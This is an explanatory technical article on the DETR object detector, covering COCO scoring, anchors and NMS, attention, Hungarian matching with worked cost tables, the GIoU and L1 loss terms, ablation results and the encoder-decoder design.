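# Detection transformers (DETR): how end-to-end set prediction works and how reliable it is

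## Object detection before DETR

Object detection is the task of finding every object from chosen classes in an image and marking its location. For each object, a detector outputs a class label such as "horse" or "cup", a bounding box (an upright rectangle drawn tightly around the object) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. DETR, short for "detection transformer", is a detector that Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI built around the transformer, a kind of neural network that came out of machine translation. It produces all the detections for an image at once as an unordered set, an approach known as set prediction. DETR is end-to-end because its output needs no further processing, apart from choosing which detections to keep by score. The leading detectors before it needed a separate step to remove duplicate detections.

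An image classifier has an easier job than a detector, because it can have one output for each class and report the class with the highest score. A detector must handle an unknown number of objects. In the dataset that Carion and colleagues used, an image contains about 7 objects on average, and one training image contains 63. The objects also have no natural order. A list with the horse first and the rider second is as correct as the reverse, so a training rule that compared the first prediction with the first annotation would penalise correct answers for their position in the list. A detector must also avoid near-duplicates, since two boxes a few pixels apart may both fit the horse well, but only one should be in the output.

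### How detectors are scored

That dataset is COCO ("Common Objects in Context"), the standard test for detectors. Its 2017 version has 80 object classes, about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. The scenes are fairly cluttered. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced it, reports an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects per image, compared with fewer than 2 categories and fewer than 3 objects in the older ImageNet and PASCAL VOC datasets.

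Scoring starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If an object's box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap in 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The same 20-pixel error on a 30-by-30 box gives an IoU of only 0.2, which is one reason small objects are hard to detect.

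The main score is average precision (AP). Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin wrote COCO's scoring program in 2015. For one class and one IoU threshold, say 0.5, the program sorts the detections in each image by confidence and keeps at most 100. In that order, it matches each detection to the real object it overlaps most, among those not yet matched, provided the IoU reaches the threshold. A matched detection is a true positive and an unmatched one is a false positive, so a second box on an object that is already matched counts as an error, however well it fits.

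Next the program pools the detections from all images, sorts them by confidence again, and works out two numbers after each one: precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Suppose there are two real objects and three detections:

| Score | What the detection does | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | finds the first object | 1.00 | 0.50 |
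| 0.8 | finds the first object again | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | finds the second object | 0.67 | 1.00 |

For each of 101 recall levels (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), the program takes the highest precision at that recall or higher, and AP is the average of the 101 values. Here 51 levels get 1.00 and 50 levels get 0.67, so AP is 0.835, or 83.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. If the duplicate had scored 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would have ranked last and AP would have been 100. AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size, and a duplicate doesn't lower AP if it ranks below all the correct detections.

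The main COCO metric, usually written just "AP", is the average over all classes and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. AP50 and AP75 use a single threshold each. AP_S covers small objects, with an area below 32² (1,024) pixels, AP_M covers medium ones, and AP_L covers large ones, with an area above 96² (9,216) pixels. The AP_S calculation excludes larger objects, so detecting them doesn't affect the score. The split by size matters because 41% of COCO's objects are small and only 24% are large, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018).

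### From image to candidate boxes

Carion and colleagues compared DETR with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from Ren, He and colleagues (2015). The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies them.

Both stages read features from a backbone, a convolutional network pretrained to classify photographs, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Backbones from the common ResNet family produce a series of grids whose cells cover 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side. The coarser grids carry more information about what is in the image, and the finer ones carry more about where it is. An object at COCO's upper size limit for "small" fills about one cell of the coarsest grid.

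*Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) introduced the feature pyramid, which combines coarse and fine grids. The pyramid starts from the coarsest grid, doubles its resolution, adds the backbone's own grid of that size, and repeats this down to the finest level. The detector then makes predictions at every level. In Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the pyramid raised AP from 31.6 to 33.9. Most of the gain was on small objects, where AP_S rose from 13.2 to 17.8, while AP_L fell from 47.1 to 45.8. Fine grids alone are not enough, since in a related test with a fixed set of candidate regions, removing the path that carries information from the coarse levels to the fine ones lowered AP from 33.9 to 24.9.

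Faster R-CNN places anchors on these grids. Anchors are reference boxes of preset sizes and shapes, and the original version has nine at every grid cell (three areas times three aspect ratios), so a 1000-by-600-pixel image gets roughly 20,000. For each anchor, a small network outputs a score for "object or background" and four corrections that move and stretch the anchor into a better box. The horizontal shift, for example, is $t_x = (x - x_a)/w_a$, where $x$ is the horizontal centre of the predicted box and $x_a$ and $w_a$ are the anchor's horizontal centre and width.

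Training needs a rule for matching anchors to objects. Ren and colleagues label an anchor positive if its IoU with a real object is above 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that object. Other anchors count as background if their IoU with every object is below 0.3, and the rest are ignored during training. Under this one-to-many assignment, one horse can have several positive anchors, and the network is trained to detect it from each of them. The first stage's best candidates, about 2,000 per image during training, go to the second stage, which classifies each one and adjusts its box again.

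Single-stage detectors skip the proposals and classify every anchor directly. RetinaNet, the subject of Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, is the best-known example here. It covers each image with about 100,000 candidates and assigns an anchor to an object from an IoU of 0.5 and to background below 0.4. The trouble is that background candidates can outnumber real objects by about 1,000 to 1, and their many small losses swamp the few that matter. The authors' remedy, the focal loss, multiplies the usual classification loss by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets better:

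$$FL(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma}\log(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With $\gamma = 2$, a candidate with $p_t = 0.9$ contributes a hundredth of its former loss. With this change, RetinaNet reached an AP of 39.1 on COCO's test images, above the best published two-stage results of the time.

All of these designs depend on hand-made choices. When Ren and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN to one anchor per position, its accuracy on PASCAL VOC dropped from 69.9 to 65.8 or 66.7, depending on the anchor's size. Carion and colleagues cite sensitivity to the anchors, and to the rules that assign objects to them, as a reason to build a detector without either.

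### Non-maximum suppression

One-to-many assignment trains several candidates to detect the same object, so the finished detector outputs several boxes for it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that are left.

For example, a detector might predict three "horse" boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Box A scores 0.95. Box B scores 0.90 and lies 10 pixels to the right of A, so their IoU is 0.82. Box C scores 0.80 and lies 60 pixels to the right of A, so their IoU is 0.25. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, NMS correctly keeps A, deletes B as a duplicate, and keeps C, which is a second horse.

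If the second horse stands closer, so that C is only 25 pixels to the right of A, the IoU of A and C is 0.60. NMS then deletes C along with B, although C is a correct box around a real horse. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a photograph of two overlapping horses, scored 0.95 and 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would save C but also let less accurate duplicates through. A fourth box on the first horse, 30 pixels to the left of A, has an IoU of 0.54 with A. This is lower than C's 0.60, so no threshold can delete the duplicate and keep C.

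Bodla and colleagues proposed lowering the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. In the simplest version, if a box's IoU with the kept box exceeds the threshold, its score is multiplied by one minus that IoU. C's score then drops to 0.32 and B's to 0.16, so the real horse outranks the duplicate. On COCO, a smoother variant of the rule raised Faster R-CNN's AP only modestly, from 24.4 to 25.5, but raised average recall at 100 detections per image from 37.1 to 45.3. Standard NMS had evidently been deleting many correct boxes.

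Stewart and Andriluka (2015), in *End-to-end people detection in crowded scenes*, attributed the difficulty to NMS having access only to box positions and scores, not to the image itself. Their detector used a recurrent network, which outputs people one after another and keeps a memory of those it has already reported. In training, the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the lowest total cost, matched each real person with exactly one prediction, and DETR later used the same kind of matching. On webcam images of crowds, the detector reached an AP of 0.78 (on a 0-to-1 scale, at an IoU threshold of 0.5), against 0.67 for an older detector with the same image features and NMS. It still needed a stitching step to remove repeats between neighbouring regions of the image, and Carion and colleagues note that researchers had tried such recurrent designs only on small datasets and never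 against modern detectors.

### Attention and the transformer

DETR replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, whose basic operation is attention. Attention lets one vector collect information from a group of others. The collecting vector supplies a query, and each member of the group supplies a key and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The query is compared with each key by taking their dot product, a single number that is large when the two point the same way. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the dot products for three members are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first member's value.

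Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, also scale each dot product before the softmax. For one query $q$ and a group of $n$ members with keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the calculation is:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on member $i$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one member and training stalls. In practice, a transformer handles many queries at once, storing the queries, keys and values as the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Transformers run several attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each of which learns its own way of making queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used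 eight heads.

Self-attention and cross-attention differ in where their vectors come from. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) expresses both with the same formulas, $Q = XW^Q$, $K = YW^K$ and $V = YW^V$, in which the $W$ matrices are learned. In self-attention, $X$ and $Y$ are the same group of vectors, which exchange information among themselves, while in cross-attention they are different groups and $X$ takes information from $Y$. Neither kind accounts for order, so a transformer has to add a position signal to its inputs to represent the order of words or the part of the image a feature came from.

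A transformer consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a stack of layers (six in the original transformer), each of which applies self-attention to the input and then passes each position separately through a small network. The decoder is a similar stack, but each layer also applies cross-attention to the encoder's output. In translation, the encoder processes the source sentence and the decoder generates the translation word by word, with a mask that stops each position from using later words. Carion and colleagues dropped the word-by-word order, and their decoder processes all the objects in parallel.

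## The training loss: one prediction for each object

DETR outputs the same number of predictions, N, for every image, and Carion and colleagues set N to 100 in all their models. Each prediction consists of a box and a list of probabilities that add up to 1, with one entry for each object class and one for "no object". COCO images have about seven annotated objects on average. Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how far the 100 predictions are from the annotated objects. To compute it, DETR first pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, then adds up the errors of the pairs.

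### The cost of a pair

To give the two lists the same length, DETR pads the list of real objects with "no object" entries. If an image contains four objects, to take the example in Hugging Face's *DETR* documentation, the padded list has 96 such entries. DETR then searches for the pairing $\hat{\sigma}$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{match}}(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)})$$

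Here $y_i$ is entry $i$ of the padded list, and $\sigma(i)$ is the number of the prediction paired with it. For a real object with class $c$ and box $b$, and a prediction with probabilities $\hat{p}$ and box $\hat{b}$, the matching cost is:

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\hat{p}(c) + 5\,\lVert b - \hat{b} \rVert_1 + 2\,L_{\text{GIoU}}(b, \hat{b})$$

Pairing a prediction with a "no object" entry always adds 0 to the matching cost. These entries therefore don't affect which pairing has the lowest total cost, and the search can skip them. The matching code in detrex, an open-source library of DETR-type detectors that adapts Facebook's original code, compares predictions with real objects only.

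The term $-\hat{p}(c)$ lowers the matching cost when the prediction gives a high probability to the object's class. The L1 distance $\lVert b - \hat{b} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two boxes' horizontal centre positions, vertical centre positions, widths and heights. DETR predicts these four numbers directly as fractions of the image's size, without starting from an anchor.

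A weakness of the L1 distance is that it depends on the object's size. If a prediction is off to the side by a tenth of the object's width, the distance is 0.02 for an object that takes up a fifth of the image's width, but only 0.005 for one that takes up a twentieth. The IoU, which COCO uses for scoring, is 0.82 in both cases. Anchor-based detectors reduce this problem by measuring errors relative to the anchor's size, but DETR has no anchors.

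IoU itself would be an obvious replacement, but it is 0 for all boxes that don't overlap, however near or far they are. A network with a prediction in the wrong place would then get no signal about which way to move it. Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Intersection over Union*, proposed a version without this plateau, generalized IoU or GIoU:

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |U|}{|C|}, \qquad L_{\text{GIoU}} = 1 - \text{GIoU}$$

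In this formula $|U|$ is the area that the two boxes cover together, and $|C|$ is the area of the smallest box that encloses both. (The appendix to the DETR paper has "largest" here, which must be a slip.) The subtracted fraction is the share of the enclosing box that neither box fills. If a real box has sides of 0.2 and a prediction of the same size is at the same height but 0.4 too far to the right, the enclosing box measures 0.6 by 0.2, a third of it is empty, and GIoU is −0.33. If the prediction is only 0.3 too far to the right, a fifth of the enclosing box is empty and GIoU rises to −0.2, while IoU is 0 in both cases. GIoU ranges from −1 to 1, so its loss ranges from 0 to 2. According to Stanford's project page, *Generalized Intersection over Union*, one reason for building GIoU on IoU was that IoU doesn't depend on scale.

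When one box lies entirely inside the other, the enclosing box has no empty space, so GIoU becomes plain IoU, as *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) points out. A small box then gets the same GIoU in the corner of a large one as in the middle. DETR's L1 term still separates these two cases because it includes the position of the centre.

To see how the terms combine in a single cost entry, suppose a real horse has a box centred at (0.5, 0.5) with sides of 0.2. A prediction gives "horse" a probability of 0.8, and its box is the same size but centred at (0.52, 0.5).

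- The class term is −0.8.
- The L1 distance is 0.02, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.1.
- The boxes overlap in an area of 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 and together cover 0.044, so the IoU is 0.818. The smallest enclosing box also has an area of 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.044, so GIoU is 0.818 too. The GIoU loss is 0.182, and multiplying it by 2 gives 0.364.

The total is −0.8 + 0.1 + 0.364, or about −0.34. The lowest possible cost is −1, for a perfect box with a class probability of 1. The detrex code uses minus GIoU where the paper has one minus GIoU, so it would give about −2.34 for the same pair. The cost of every pair shifts by the same 2 points, so the best pairing doesn't change.

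### Finding the cheapest pairing

DETR computes such a cost for every real object and every prediction, which gives a table with 700 entries for an image with seven objects. A smaller table is enough to show the difficulty. It has two real objects, A and B, and three predictions:

| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Object B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

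Choosing the lowest-cost pair first matches A to prediction 1, at a cost of 0.2. B is then matched to prediction 2 at a cost of 1.6, for a total of 1.8. Matching A to prediction 2 (0.3) and B to prediction 1 (0.4) instead brings the total down to 0.7. The other four pairings have total costs between 1.9 and 3.1.

*Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (De Plaen, De Plaen and colleagues, 2023) compares this one-to-one pairing with two simpler rules, both of which fail on this table. One rule gives each prediction to the object it fits best, as anchor-based detectors do. All three predictions fit A better than B, so B would get none. The other rule gives each object its best prediction, so both objects would get prediction 1. Anchor-based detectors can use such rules because they have thousands of candidates and NMS, both of which DETR lacks.

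With seven objects and 100 predictions there are about 80 trillion possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all. Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 and named it after the Hungarian mathematicians whose work he used. It relies on the fact that, in a square table whose rows and columns are paired one to one, adding a number to a whole row or column changes the total of every pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best.

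To make the example square, add a "no object" row with a cost of 0 in each column. Subtracting the smallest entry of each row (0.2 for A and 0.4 for B) leaves these costs:

| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Object B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| "No object" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If it were possible to pick three zeros, one in each row and each column, the search would be over, because no pairing can cost less than 0 when no entry is negative. But A and B have only one zero each, and both are in the column of prediction 1. The cheapest way out is A's 0.1 for prediction 2. The algorithm subtracts 0.1 from the rows of A and B and adds 0.1 to the column of prediction 1, so that nothing becomes negative:

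| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Object B | 0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| "No object" | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros now give a complete pairing of A with prediction 2, B with prediction 1, and "no object" with prediction 3. Its total cost in the original table is 0.7, and no other pairing has a lower total because this one uses only zeros in the adjusted table. Larger tables need more rounds of the same adjustment.

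The search also makes the loss independent of the order of the predictions. In the example, comparing the two lists position by position would give a total of 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, but if the network output the same predictions in the order 2, 1, 3, the total would be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. With the Hungarian algorithm, changing the order only rearranges the columns of the table, so each object still gets the same box and the total stays 0.7. Reordering the annotations rearranges the rows, with the same result. The decoder can therefore produce all its predictions at once, since none has to come first.

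The search adds computing time only during training, because a finished detector has no annotations to match. According to De Plaen and colleagues, the running time of the fastest versions grows with the cube of the number of predictions. They add that the algorithm makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at doing many independent calculations at once, because its steps depend on one another. The detrex code moves the cost table from the GPU to the ordinary processor and solves it there. *Beyond Hungarian* (2026) reports the same two problems and proposes a way of training DETR-type detectors without explicit matching, with faster training and higher accuracy on COCO in its reported results.

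### The Hungarian loss

Once DETR has found the pairing $\hat{\sigma}$, it computes the loss that actually changes the network's weights. Carion and colleagues call it the Hungarian loss:

$$L_{\text{Hungarian}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ -w_i \log \hat{p}_{\hat{\sigma}(i)}(c_i) + \mathbb{1}_{\{c_i \neq \varnothing\}}\, L_{\text{box}}(b_i, \hat{b}_{\hat{\sigma}(i)}) \right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for "no object", and $\mathbb{1}_{\{c_i \neq \varnothing\}}$ is 1 for real objects and 0 for the padding, so only predictions paired with a real object have a box loss. $L_{\text{box}}$ is the same combination as in the matching cost, 5 times the L1 distance plus 2 times the GIoU loss, but here DETR divides it by the number of objects in the batch of training images. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for real objects and 0.1 for "no object", so in an image with seven objects, the 93 "no object" terms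 have a total weight of 9.3 instead of 93. Faster R-CNN deals with the same imbalance by training on only a sample of its background candidates.

For the horse in the earlier example, the class part of the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 and the box part is 0.1 + 0.364 = 0.46 before the division, for a total of 0.69. The matching cost of the same pair was −0.34. The two differ only in the class term, because the cost uses the probability itself and the loss uses its logarithm.

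Carion and colleagues use plain probabilities in the cost because these are on a scale comparable to that of the box terms and gave better results in practice. To illustrate the point about scale, suppose two predictions are candidates for one horse. Prediction P has exactly the right box but gives "horse" a probability of only 0.05 and "no object" 0.95. Prediction Q gives "horse" 0.6 and "no object" 0.4, but its box is shifted sideways by half the horse's width. If the horse's box has sides of 0.2, the box terms for Q add up to 1.83.

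With probabilities, P's matching cost is −0.05 and Q's is −0.6 + 1.83 = 1.23, so P is matched to the horse. With logarithms, P's cost would be 3.00 and Q's would be 0.51 + 1.83 = 2.34, so Q would be matched to the horse even though its box has an IoU of only 0.33. A probability can change the cost by at most 1, while a logarithm has no upper limit, so using probabilities gives the position of the box more weight in the matching. The classification loss then corrects P's label.

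The logarithm is useful in the loss because it strongly corrects predictions that are badly wrong about the class, while the plain probability would barely correct them. A network learns from the gradient of the loss, which determines the direction and strength of each correction. P gives "horse" a probability of $p = 0.05$. For the score that softmax turns into this probability, the gradient of $-\log p$ is $p - 1$, or −0.95, while the gradient of $-p$ would be $-p(1-p)$, or about −0.05.

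### What the predictions learn from it

A prediction without an object contributes only $-0.1 \log \hat{p}(\varnothing)$ to the loss. This has no box term, so training doesn't directly correct the prediction's box. The gradient on its "no object" score is $0.1 \times (\hat{p}(\varnothing) - 1)$, and the gradient on the score of each class $k$ is $0.1 \times \hat{p}(k)$. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the "no object" score and lowers each class score in proportion to that class's current probability.

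Suppose a second prediction on the horse gives "horse" 0.8, "no object" 0.15 and everything else 0.05, but a slightly better prediction is matched to the horse instead. The second prediction's gradient is 0.08 on "horse" and −0.085 on "no object". If it had been matched, its gradient on "horse" would have been −0.2. Two nearly identical predictions can therefore get opposite corrections, and training gradually lowers the duplicate's score. *MDS-DETR* (2026) likewise attributes DETR's duplicate-free output to the rule that labels every unmatched prediction as background. This also means that a prediction with a very accurate box can have a low score, which can mislead anyone who uses the scores to measure quality.

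The original DETR code and the detrex code both switch off gradient calculation while searching for the best pairing, so training treats the pairing as fixed and adjusts only the predictions. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Backpropagate through Hungarian in Your DETR?* that this would be legitimate if the cost and the loss were aligned, meaning that the pairing with the lowest cost also had the lowest loss. Calculating the gradient for the chosen pairs would then be enough.

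In the original DETR the two are not aligned, as the example of P and Q shows. DETR matches the horse to P, and the loss for the two predictions is 3.00 for P's class plus 0.09 for Q's "no object" term, or 3.09. If DETR matched the horse to Q instead, the loss would be 2.34 for Q's class plus 0.005 for P's "no object" term, or about 2.35.

Chen and colleagues removed the mismatch by rearranging the loss. Apart from a part that is the same for every pairing, giving an object to a prediction adds the following amount to the loss, and they used this as the new matching cost:

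$$-\log \hat{p}(c) + \log \hat{p}(\varnothing) + L_{\text{box}}(b, \hat{b})$$

The middle term is there because a prediction matched to an object no longer has to be "no object". The aligned version is mathematically tidier but performed worse. After 100 epochs on COCO with a ResNet-50 backbone, its AP was 18.9, compared with 24.1 for standard DETR. This fits with what Carion and colleagues observed about probabilities in the cost, but it doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues describe their experiments as very limited. They kept the original DETR settings, trained for a third of its shorter schedule, and did not search for weights that suited the new cost. Their formula also gives "no object" terms full weight, where DETR gives them a tenth.

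Later detectors changed the class term anyway. Most of them still combine a class cost, an L1 cost and a GIoU cost, according to *Detection Transformer with Stable Matching* (2023), but the class cost comes from RetinaNet's focal loss. These detectors give each class its own score $p$ between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The detrex version of the cost is:

$$0.25\,(1-p)^2(-\log p) \;-\; 0.75\,p^2\,(-\log(1-p))$$

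The left part is the focal loss the prediction would have for this class if it were paired with the object, and the right part is the loss if it were not. The difference is what the pairing adds to the classification loss, so the class cost is aligned with the loss in much the way Chen and colleagues wanted. P and Q, with scores of 0.05 and 0.6, have class costs of about 0.68 and −0.23. This gap of 0.9 is between the 0.55 from plain probabilities and the 2.5 from logarithms, and it is small enough that P would still be matched to the object because of its better box.

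### Losses after each decoder layer

DETR's decoder has six layers, and each one updates the 100 vectors that become the final predictions. Carion and colleagues found it helpful to compute a Hungarian loss after every layer instead of only after the last, especially because it helped the model output the correct number of objects of each class. During training, each layer's output goes through the same small networks that produce the final classes and boxes, and DETR matches and scores the results as if they were final. The losses from the first five layers, called auxiliary losses, give those layers a gradient that doesn't have to pass through all the later layers first.

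Since each layer is matched separately, a prediction can be assigned the horse after layer 2 and "no object" after layer 6. Once trained, the detector uses only the last layer's output. Hugging Face's version of DETR leaves the auxiliary losses off by default, so anyone who wants to train the model as Carion and colleagues did has to switch them on. The later *MDS-DETR* applies its one-to-one loss only to the last decoder layer.

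### How much each box term contributes

Carion and colleagues tested the box terms by training DETR without one or the other for 300 epochs. They kept the class term in every run because training is impossible without it. These are the results on COCO's validation images:

| Box terms | AP | AP50 | AP_S | AP_M | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and GIoU | 40.6 | 61.6 | 19.9 | 44.3 | 60.2 |
| GIoU only | 39.9 | 61.6 | 19.9 | 43.2 | 57.9 |
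| L1 only | 35.8 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 39.8 | 57.9 |

Leaving out GIoU lowers AP by 4.8 points. The drop is largest for small objects, where AP_S falls by almost a third. This is to be expected, because the L1 distance is tiny for small boxes even when they are badly placed. Leaving out L1 lowers AP by only 0.7 points and doesn't affect small objects or AP50, so the L1 term seems to help mainly with the exact placement of medium and large boxes.

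The terms appear in both the matching cost and the loss, and Carion and colleagues describe the experiment as testing the two together, so we can't tell from the results whether GIoU matters more for choosing the pairs or for correcting the boxes afterwards. They also used the same weights in every run, and they acknowledge that other ways of combining the terms might give different results. For their improved Faster R-CNN, they did search for the best weights and ended up with GIoU alone.

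### One match per object, and matches that switch

One-to-one matching prevents duplicates, but it also limits what DETR can learn from each image. If an image has seven objects and DETR makes 100 predictions, the loss trains seven of them to match an object's class and box, and the other 93 only to output "no object". One-to-many assignment provides several training examples for each object. *Mr. DETR++* (2024) calls DETR's one-to-one rule sparse supervision and gives it as a reason for slow training.

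The pairing can also change abruptly, because each object is paired with only one prediction. Suppose two predictions for the same horse have matching costs of 0.30 and 0.31. If an update to the network raises the first cost by 0.02, the horse is paired with the second prediction instead. Training then pushes the first prediction towards "no object" instead of "horse", although that prediction has hardly changed.

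With two objects, a small change in one prediction can change both matches. Suppose object A has a matching cost of 0.30 with prediction 1 and 0.50 with prediction 2, while object B has a matching cost of 0.50 with prediction 1 and 0.71 with prediction 2. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 1.01, and the reverse gives 1.00, so the matching uses the reverse. If prediction 2's probability for B's class rises from 0.80 to 0.82, its matching cost with B drops to 0.69. The totals are then 0.99 and 1.00, so the two predictions exchange objects and each box has to move towards a different target.

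In *DN-DETR*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) devised a way to measure such switches. After each epoch, they record which object, if any, each prediction is matched to, and count the predictions whose match has changed since the previous epoch. Either of the switches above would add 2 to the count. COCO's validation images contain 7.36 objects on average, so the average count per image can be at most 14.72, which would mean that every object had moved to a prediction that previously had none.

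Some switching is unavoidable at the start of training, because the predictions, and so the first pairing, are essentially random. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, identify this randomness and the noise between epochs as sources of instability. Like Li and colleagues, they link the instability to DETR's long training time, but the two groups disagree about how much of the delay it explains.

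## From image to boxes: encoder, object queries and decoder

The Hungarian loss works with any network that outputs a fixed number of classes and boxes. The network that Carion and colleagues built for it has four parts: a backbone, a transformer encoder, a transformer decoder and a pair of small output networks. All of them consist of standard components, and the code for running a trained model takes fewer than 50 lines in PyTorch, a common deep-learning library. An image 800 pixels high and 1,280 pixels wide changes shape as follows on its way through:

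| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Input image | 800 × 1,280 pixels, 3 colour values each |
| Backbone (ResNet-50) | 25 × 40 positions, 2,048 numbers each |
| Projection | 25 × 40 positions, 256 numbers each |
| Encoder, six layers | 1,000 vectors of 256 numbers |
| Decoder, six layers | 100 vectors of 256 numbers |
| Output networks | 100 sets of class probabilities and 100 boxes |

### The image as a sequence

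DETR uses only its backbone's coarsest grid, whose cells are 32 pixels on a side. This is one reason it is weak on small objects. For the example image, the grid has 25 rows and 40 columns, or 1,000 positions. A 1×1 convolution, which applies the same learned weights at each position separately, then shortens each position's vector from 2,048 numbers to 256. A transformer takes a sequence as input, so DETR lays the rows of the grid end to end.

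Position 41 in this sequence comes from the cell directly below position 1, so the transformer needs a position signal that covers both dimensions. DETR gives each position a second vector of 256 numbers, called the position encoding. Half of the numbers encode the row and half the column, using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. DETR adds this encoding to the queries and keys of every attention layer in the encoder, but not to the values. Position can therefore affect how much weight a vector gets, but the information that attention passes on comes only from the image features.

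### What the encoder contributes

In each encoder layer, the 1,000 positions exchange information through self-attention. Each of the eight heads uses queries, keys and values of 32 numbers and computes a million weights, one for every pair of positions. The layer adds the result to its input, which is called a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, expanding its vector to 2,048 numbers and reducing it back to 256.

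The output has the same shape as the input, but each vector can now hold information from anywhere in the image. Meta AI's *End-to-end object detection with Transformers* (2020), the announcement of DETR, gives an illustration rather than a test of why this might help: if there is a person on a beach, a half-hidden object is more likely to be a surfboard.

Carion and colleagues tested the encoder's value by training models with different numbers of encoder layers. They trained these models for 300 epochs, as in their other architecture tests and their tests of the box terms, so the standard model's AP is 40.6 instead of the 42.0 it reaches after 500.

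| Encoder layers | AP | AP_S | AP_M | AP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 16.8 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 40.1 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| 6 (standard) | 40.6 | 19.9 | 44.3 | 60.2 |
| 12 | 41.6 | 19.8 | 44.9 | 61.9 |

Without an encoder, AP falls by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. The relative loss is greater on small objects, though, at 16% (3.1 points) compared with 10% on large ones. Carion and colleagues suggest that the encoder uses the whole scene to separate objects from one another. Most of the benefit comes from the first three encoder layers, and going from six to twelve helps large objects but not small ones.

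They also plotted the encoder's attention weights for a few points in an image. For a point on one object, the high weights were mostly on that same object, so the encoder seems to separate individual objects before the decoder runs. This fits the explanation, but plots of a few points can't show how often this separation happens.

Removing all feed-forward networks from the encoder and decoder lowered AP by 2.3 points, a small loss given that they hold 12.6 million of the transformer's 17.8 million weights. Removing the image's position encodings from both encoder and decoder lowered AP by 7.8 points to 32.8, which is still surprisingly high for a model with no explicit information about position. Presumably the backbone's features carry some of that information themselves.

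How DETR supplies the position encodings matters less. AP fell by 1.3 points when only the decoder received them, by 1.4 when the model added them only once at the input, as in the original transformer, and by 1.0 when they were learned instead of fixed.

### Object queries

The decoder starts with 100 vectors of 256 zeros, one for each prediction. With nothing to distinguish them, all 100 would go through the same calculations and produce the same box. The object queries prevent this because each is a different vector of 256 learned numbers that belongs to one prediction. DETR adds it to that prediction's decoder vector whenever it uses that vector as a query or key in attention. The decoder vectors change from layer to layer, while the object queries stay the same in all six layers. Hugging Face's documentation describes the object queries as both learned and initially zero, but only the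 decoder vectors start at zero.

The object queries stay the same for every image, because they are learned in training and then fixed, like the network's other weights. Any difference between the predictions for two images must therefore come from the encoder's output. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) calls the decoder's use of a fixed set of queries the key innovation of the DETR family, which now includes real-time detectors.

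### Inside a decoder layer

Each decoder layer first applies self-attention among the 100 decoder vectors, so the predictions can influence one another. Each decoder vector then collects information from the 1,000 positions of the encoder's output through cross-attention. This takes 100,000 attention weights per head, a tenth as many as in an encoder layer. The layer ends with a feed-forward network like the encoder's.

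The decoder's first self-attention step has no effect because its values come from the decoder vectors without the object queries added, and those vectors are still zero. The predictions therefore can't influence one another until the second layer. Carion and colleagues note that a program can skip the first step.

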